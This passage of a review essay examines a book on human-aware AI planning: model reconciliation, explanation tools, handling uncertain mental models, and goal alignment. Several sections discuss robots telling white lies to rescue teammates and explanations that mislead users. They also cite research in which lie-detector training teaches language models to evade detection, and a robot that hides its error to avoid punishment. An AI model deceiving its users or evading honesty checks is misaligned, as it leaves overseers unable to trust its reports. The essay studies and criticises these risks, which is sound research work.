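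The wording of the statements also favoured the lies. Each statement about a lie included the claim that it improved the team's performance or made the explanation more effective, so participants did not have to consider whether the robot might be mistaken. In the blocked-path scenario, they rated whether it was fine "to provide this untrue information", though nobody in that scenario provides any information. With about 50 people in a group, a difference of ten percentage points on a single question is about five people.

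One result weakens the case for white lies. Participants also rated a short, true explanation of the roundabout route: the left and right parts of the building are not connected in the upper half of the map. The planner had not used this fact to choose the route. When the teammate was human, more than half of participants approved of the explanation and only 15% objected. Support was higher in the groups with a robot. Saving time does not justify a lie if a true summary is just as short.

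In *Should My Agent Lie for Me?* (2023), Sarkadi, Mei and Awad later asked people in the United States what they thought of AI that deceives in various jobs, and compared the answers with views of humans who deceive in the same jobs. They report both similarities and differences, so one rescue scenario is a narrow basis for generalizing about machines.

### Does the framework keep the robot honest?

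The preface takes a firmer line than the chapter on lies, which sets the moral questions aside. In it, the authors warn that "trust can be weaponized in far more insidious ways than a rampaging robot", and cite social media companies' targeting of individual users as an example. They write that white lies may hold human society together, but that it isn't clear we want machines to tell them. They believe machines should be designed for our benefit, and should not exploit what they know about our minds with the intent to cause harm.

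This principle does not settle the cases in the ninth chapter, because a robot that tells a white lie for the good of the team intends no harm. Chakraborti and Kambhampati stress that such a lie can arise without malice or a badly specified goal. A robot can have the objective its designers intended and calculate that a false statement is the best way to achieve it.

They compare the robot to a doctor, who also knows more than the other party and may think the truth would do harm. A text in the Hippocratic tradition advises doctors to hide most things from the patient. Support for this has fallen greatly among both doctors and patients, and hiding things makes it unclear what the patient is consenting to. In a 2004 case, a court held a surgeon liable for not mentioning a 1–2% risk of paralysis, without requiring proof that the patient would have refused the operation. *When is it OK for AI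 to lie?* (ASU News, 2019) raises the case of a medical AI that hides cancer scan results from the doctor.

The comparison with placebos also suggests why a lie that helps once may do harm as a policy. A placebo works only while patients trust their doctors, and that trust will decline as the practice becomes known. Chakraborti and Kambhampati add that this "does not bode well" for lies by machines, since most people will deal with the same machines for a long time. An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018), made the same comparison but did not draw this conclusion.

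Others have approached the problem through trust or rules for what a machine may assert. Kim, Lu and colleagues (2021) propose a trust-based answer in *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* On such a view, lying to a rescue team seems hard to justify, because its members must act on reports they cannot check. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines a lie as a false statement chosen for the speaker's benefit, which might not cover a white lie told for the team. But it defines an honest AI system as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe, which rules out white lies whoever benefits.

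A minimally complete explanation would pass that test but could still leave someone with false beliefs. As a partial remedy, *Truthful AI* suggests asking a truthful system further questions to find out whether an earlier answer was misleading. In the rescue example, the commander could ask what else is wrong with the old map.

The book's framework contains one safeguard, the rule that every correction must be true in the robot's model. But the rule is a restriction on the search, and a designer can remove it without changing anything else. A correction that follows the rule can also still be false if the robot's model is wrong. The general planning problem in the second chapter is no stricter, since it lets the designer choose any effect on the person's beliefs as the robot's aim.

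Monotonic explanations, which remain valid whatever else the person learns about the robot's model, offer some further protection against lies, though the book does not discuss this. When the statements are simply true or false, an explanation made up entirely of lies can't be monotonic, because correcting the lies returns the person to the model in which the plan looked wrong. A designer could therefore exclude such lies by requiring monotonic explanations, but the explanations would be longer, and the requirement would also be the designer's choice.

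A machine that learns to explain itself from people's reactions may learn to mislead them. Sreedharan and colleagues warn in their opening chapter that users can be satisfied with misleading explanations that tell them what they want to hear. They give the example of a language model that generates plausible reasons for decisions it did not make, and advise against training a system end to end on which explanations make users happy. They want explanations to be sound, meaning that the stated reason is the real one. If a bank's program gives lack of collateral as its reason for refusing a loan, it should change its decision when the applicant provides some.

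*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) addresses a related problem in language models, where training with lie detectors can make a model more honest or teach it to evade the detectors. The paper counts omission as lying, along with fabrication, exaggeration and minimisation. In one of its scenarios, a robotic dance coach has taught a dancer the wrong moves and does not say so, to avoid punishment. The book's framework would not flag this omission unless the designer had assigned a penalty to the dancer's false belief.

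Chakraborti and Kambhampati accept that the answer lies outside the mathematics, in "a collective reckoning of the ethics of human-machine interactions". They also acknowledge that all the deceptive behaviour in their study came from slightly modified versions of algorithms that Chakraborti had developed to help people. The book's last chapter leaves open the question of safeguards, but says that machines that model trust will need some guarantee that people do not trust them more than they should.

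## How have courses and later research used the book?

Tanya Braun's lecture slides *Human-aware Planning*, the last of seven units in a University of Münster course on automated planning, cover mental models, the three measures of understandable behaviour, and model reconciliation. Braun based the slides on material from Kambhampati's group and tells students the content is also in the "HA-AI" (human-aware AI) book. The slides cite the group's papers for individual methods, so the book is further reading for the course.

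The unit ends with the trade-off between explaining a plan and acting as expected. It has one slide on how a robot could find out what someone believes, and a few lines on how people and robots may use different concepts. These two problems limit the book's methods most in practice, and the first already affects the programs that the authors and their collaborators have built.

### Programs built on the framework

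RADAR, which the book describes in its tenth chapter, helps people make plans. In the book's example, a commander has to put out a fire in Tempe and chooses some of the steps, and RADAR fills in the rest. The commander asks why the plan now includes notifying the fire chief. RADAR gives a minimally complete explanation, which is that in its model someone must alert the chief before big engines or rescuers can be sent out. The commander accepts this for the rescuers but rejects it for the engines. RADAR then corrects its model and makes a new plan.

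This veto departs from the theory, which treats the robot's model as true and corrects only the person's. The change is sensible because a commander may know about a procedure that the program's designers didn't, but it also means a commander who is wrong can put the mistake into the planner.

A later version, RADAR-X, lets users reply to a plan with part of a plan they would prefer. If their request is impossible, it explains why and then offers the closest plan it can find, a choice of partial requests that would work, or a list of the steps that conflict. The only user study the chapter mentions tested a version for drawing up plans of study.

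D3WA+ is for people who write planning models. It extends an IBM tool that designers use to describe a chatbot's possible conversations as a planning problem. If the planner finds no conversation that reaches the goal, or leaves out one that the designer expected, the designer can ask why. To answer the second question, D3WA+ adds the expected conversation as a requirement and explains why the problem then has no solution. It looks for the smallest set of facts that makes the problem unsolvable and hides the rest, so the designer has less to check. It also shows a step that the planner can never reach and an example of a conversation that fails. The designer's beliefs are the standard here, so the written model has to change to match them.

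Language models can now also be used to write planning models. *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025), a survey of this work, argues that having a language model write the planning model for a separate planner is more promising than having it plan directly, because people can verify the planner's work. Even a correct planner will solve the wrong problem if the planning model misstates what the user wanted, so the issue D3WA+ addresses remains.

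### When the robot does not know what the person believes

For most of the book, Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the robot knows the mental model exactly. They drop this assumption in the sixth chapter. They point out that a robot can't generally learn what people expect of it by watching them, because their behavior shows how they would do the task themselves.

A robot often knows most of the mental model but is unsure about a few statements. In one search-and-rescue example, it is unsure about four: whether the commander thinks the first path is usable, whether they think the second is, whether they think the robot can use its hands, and whether they know it needs its hands to clear rubble. This gives $2^4 = 16$ possible mental models. A *conformant explanation* is a single set of corrections that makes the robot's plan optimal in all of them.

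The robot can check two models instead of all sixteen. In the easiest, actions have all their uncertain benefits and none of their uncertain requirements. In the hardest, they have all the uncertain requirements and none of the uncertain benefits. A plan that works in the hardest model works in all the others. If the easiest model contains no better plan, no other model does, because extra requirements never make new plans possible. A plan that passes both tests is therefore optimal in every possible model.

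The drawback is that the robot may tell people things they already know. In the example, the commander already knew one of the explanation's three corrections. The robot can avoid this by asking questions first, as it did when it asked whether the commander knew that a path had collapsed.

A standard search would often avoid such questions because it adds up the costs of both answers. Suppose a full explanation costs 3 and a question costs 1. If the answer is helpful, the robot doesn't need to say anything more, but otherwise it still has to give the full explanation. The total cost of asking is then $1 + 0 + 3 = 4$, which is worse than explaining straight away. The authors therefore discount the higher-cost answer. With a discount of 0.5, the total is $1 + 0 + 1.5 = 2.5$, so the robot asks the question.

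A robot with no estimate of the mental model can learn from other people's reactions. The book proposes asking people to judge whether each step of a plan makes sense after they receive various messages about the robot. A program learns to predict these judgements, and the robot looks for the set of messages that requires the least communication and should make every step understandable. The robot never has to work out what anyone believes, but the method relies on new users resembling the people who supplied the data. All the messages are true in the robot's model, but the method could still select whichever truths people find most reassuring.

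*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that an assistive robot knows its user's mental model, because describing all their beliefs to it would burden users. A robot with cameras also keeps updating its own model of the world, which can diverge from the user's at any time. The paper instead has a language model predict where the two differ from the user's question and the robot's records. This is promising because questions often reveal beliefs. Someone who asks why the robot isn't bringing the cup from the table probably thinks there is a cup on the table. But if the prediction is wrong, the robot will correct a belief the user never held.

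Even when the robot knows the mental model, a search can't tell which of several equally short explanations people would prefer. Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?*, tested whether a language model could pick out the most plausible changes to a planning model. They gave it two repair tasks: making an unsolvable problem solvable, and making a given plan work. They compared three arrangements:

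- The language model did the whole task alone.
- A search found changes that were guaranteed to work, and the language model chose the likeliest.
- The language model ranked up to 20 likely changes, and a search used the ranking to find a combination that worked.

The second and third arrangements can fail to find an answer, but any answer the search verifies will work. Caglar and colleagues described the results as promising. They used OpenAI's models from 2023, so the comparison doesn't reflect what current language models can do. The division of labour still makes sense for explanations, since a plausible correction is useless if it doesn't justify the plan.

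*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* questions the goal of proving that a plan is optimal. Hybrid systems combine separate actions with continuous change, such as a battery that drains while a robot drives. No algorithm can find optimal plans for all such systems, so a robot that had to prove its plan optimal could sometimes give no explanation. Showing that the plan works, or that it is better than the alternative the user had in mind, would be more realistic.

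### When the robot and the person use different terms

Model reconciliation also assumes that the robot can state its corrections in terms the person understands. A program that learned a task from images may have no such terms. In chapter 8, the authors illustrate the problem with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 video game in which a character must jump over a skull and climb a ladder to reach a key. The program plays from screen images or the contents of the game's memory, which would mean little to most players.

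The solution starts with the user's own vocabulary. The user lists concepts that seem relevant, such as "the skull is on the left", and picks out game situations that do or don't fit each one. The program uses these examples to train a classifier for each concept that judges whether it applies to a new situation.

Suppose the user asks why the character doesn't just walk left. The program tries this in the game's simulator, and the move fails because the character runs into the skull. To find out which requirement the move violated, the program does the following:

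1. List the user's concepts that were false when the move failed. Any of them might be the missing requirement.
2. Sample other situations in which moving left succeeds.
3. Cross out any concept that is false in one of these situations, since the move evidently doesn't require it.
4. Stop when one concept is left, or when the limit on samples runs out.

If the list starts with "the skull is not on the left" and "the character has the key", a single successful move without the key rules out the second. The program can then explain that the character can move left only if the skull is not on the left.

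A concept might survive this process by luck, so the program also estimates the probability that it is a requirement. Suppose a concept is true in 60% of all situations and the program starts with an estimate of 50%. If the concept isn't a requirement, the probability that it would be true in all of ten successful moves is only $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. After ten such moves, the estimate rises above 99%. But if the concept is true in 95% of situations, the same evidence raises the estimate to only about 63%. The absence of a nearby skull may well be this common, so the program could need many more samples.

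The program can explain costs in a similar way. Suppose the user suggests attacking the skull, a move added to the game for this example. The program can reply that attacking when the skull is on the left costs at least 500, while its whole plan costs 20.

If every concept is crossed out, the user's list is missing something. The program can then show the user one situation where the move fails and another where it succeeds, and prompt them for the difference. This works for concepts the user forgot to mention. The authors know of no general method for teaching people a concept they lack.

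Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues presented this method at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in April 2022, according to dblp's *BibTeX records*. Sreedharan and colleagues concede in the book that such explanations could count as lies, because they describe a model the program never used to make its decision. That seems too harsh for the skull example, because the statement about moving left is true of the game regardless of how the program made its choice. But the statement only justifies the decision, and users could easily mistake it for a description of the program's reasoning.

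### From explaining plans to understanding requests

Sreedharan (2023), in *Human-Aware AI*, traced misunderstandings between people and machines to differences in what they know, how well they reason and what terms they use. Sreedharan had already developed explanation methods for each. The next step would be to use the same framework when people instruct machines, including for value alignment, the problem of getting a machine to pursue what its user really wants.

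Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) took up this proposal in *Goal Alignment*. Most earlier work on misstated objectives dealt with the difficulty of writing reward functions, which score a machine's behavior numerically. Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that a more basic cause is that people choose their instructions by predicting what the machine will do, and their predictions are often wrong. To study this cause on its own, they leave out rewards and chance and use ordinary planning with goals.

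In the paper's example, someone asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot's easiest plan uses the nearest tea leaves, which are poor, but the person wants good ones and didn't think to say so. The person also suggests a plan: fetch a ladder, climb up to the cupboard, take the good leaves and make the tea. The robot can't climb ladders, but it can still use the suggestion to work out what result the person has in mind.

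Let $G^H$ be the goal that the person states, $G^*$ the full goal, and $S^H$ everything that would be true after the suggested plan if the person were right about the robot. Then

$$G^H \subseteq G^* \subseteq S^H$$

The first part means that people may leave things out but don't ask for anything they don't want. The second means that their plan would satisfy them if the robot worked as they believe it does. The robot has to achieve $G^*$ with as few questions as possible. It can ask about one fact at a time, such as whether the person would mind tea made without water. Asking "is that all you need?" wouldn't help, because hardly anyone would think to specify that tea should contain water.

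The algorithm works as follows:

1. Check that the robot can achieve the stated goal, and give up if it can't.
2. Look for a plan that achieves everything in $S^H$. Such a plan will satisfy the person whatever the full goal is, so the robot can use it without asking anything.
3. Otherwise, rank the unstated facts in $S^H$ by how useful it would be to ask about them, and ask about the first.
4. If the person wants that fact, add it to the goal. Give up if the robot can't achieve the larger goal.
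5. If the person doesn't need it, drop it. If the robot can now achieve everything that remains, stop asking and act.
6. Otherwise, ask about the next fact.

The ranking depends partly on how likely each fact $f$ is to belong to the full goal. The robot estimates this from the effort in the suggested plan:

$$p(f \in G^*) \propto e^{-\beta\,|C(\pi^H) - C(\hat{\pi}_f)|}$$

Here $C(\pi^H)$ is the cost of the suggested plan, and $C(\hat{\pi}_f)$ is the cost of the lowest-cost plan that achieves both the stated goal and $f$ in the mental model. The number $\beta$ reflects how reliably people choose low-cost plans. Suppose the ladder plan takes five actions and making tea with the nearest leaves takes two. If the person wants good leaves, all five actions are necessary, so the cost difference is 0 and the weight is 1. If the two-action plan would also achieve $f$, three actions are unexplained,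 and with $\beta = 1$ the weight is $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05.

Using the ladder would also explain the effort, so the robot has to ask which of the two matters. Over ten runs of the tea example, it asked 4.2 questions on average and never more than eight.

Mechergui and Sreedharan then tested the algorithm ten times on each of 25 standard planning problems. They created the stated goal by removing one random part of each problem's goal, and the mental model by deleting some preconditions and effects from the robot's model. The following table covers the problems that needed questions. It compares the sum of their average question counts with the number of questions needed to ask about every unstated fact.

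| Type of problem | Solved without questions | Questions in the other problems | If the robot asked about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 0 of 5 | 26.0 | 29 |
| Driverlog | 4 of 5 | 14.1 | 23 |
| Elevators | 3 of 5 | 20.7 | 49 |
| Logistics | 2 of 5 | 30.9 | 36 |
| Rover | 4 of 5 | 29.3 | 55 |

The robot solved 13 of the 25 problems without asking any questions, but this was due entirely to step 2, not the ranking. In the other 12, it asked roughly 63% of the possible questions. The paper doesn't compare this with asking questions in random order under the same stopping conditions, so it is unclear how much the ranking helps.

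All the users were simulated and always answered correctly. The robot also knew the mental model exactly, an assumption the book's sixth chapter tries to remove. Step 2 can also make the robot do more than anyone wants. For example, a robot that could climb would still leave the ladder by the cupboard, because the suggested plan ends with the ladder there.

Mechergui (2024) expanded the paper into a master's thesis, also called *Goal Alignment*. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) extended the idea to reward functions. It represents people's expectations as limits on how often the robot should visit certain states. A reward function is misspecified if the person thinks it will meet these expectations but the robot's best behaviour under it may not meet them.

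In Mechergui and Sreedharan's main example, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, but a supervisor confuses the two. Any reward that seems right to the supervisor will make the robot press the wrong switch. They conclude that there may be no single "true" reward function for a robot to discover, because none is right in both the person's model and the robot's.

However, the example works only if the reward is for pressing a particular switch. If the supervisor could reward the robot for reaching the safe state, the same reward function would work in both models despite the confusion about the switches. The example is therefore better evidence for telling machines what outcome we want and letting them choose the actions than for the claim that no shared reward function exists. This fits the paper's proposal to work out the person's expectations from the reward they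 wrote and then satisfy those expectations directly.

### How widely researchers use these ideas

Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan (2024), in *Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making*, reviewed research from 2020 to 2023 at four AI conferences. They found 312 papers by keyword search and kept 46 in which a machine makes a series of decisions and the researchers take people into account. Most of these model what people know or want. Few model what people believe about the machine, which is the central idea of the book. The papers also give less attention to how people reason, and the least to differences in vocabulary, for which the review cites only two papers.

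Model reconciliation was popular among the papers on explanation, and Tulli and colleagues cite five that use or study it. Most researchers in the field say user studies are important, but Tulli and colleagues name only eight papers that include them, about one in six of the total. Their search left out robotics conferences, where they expect more work on people as supervisors and teammates of machines.
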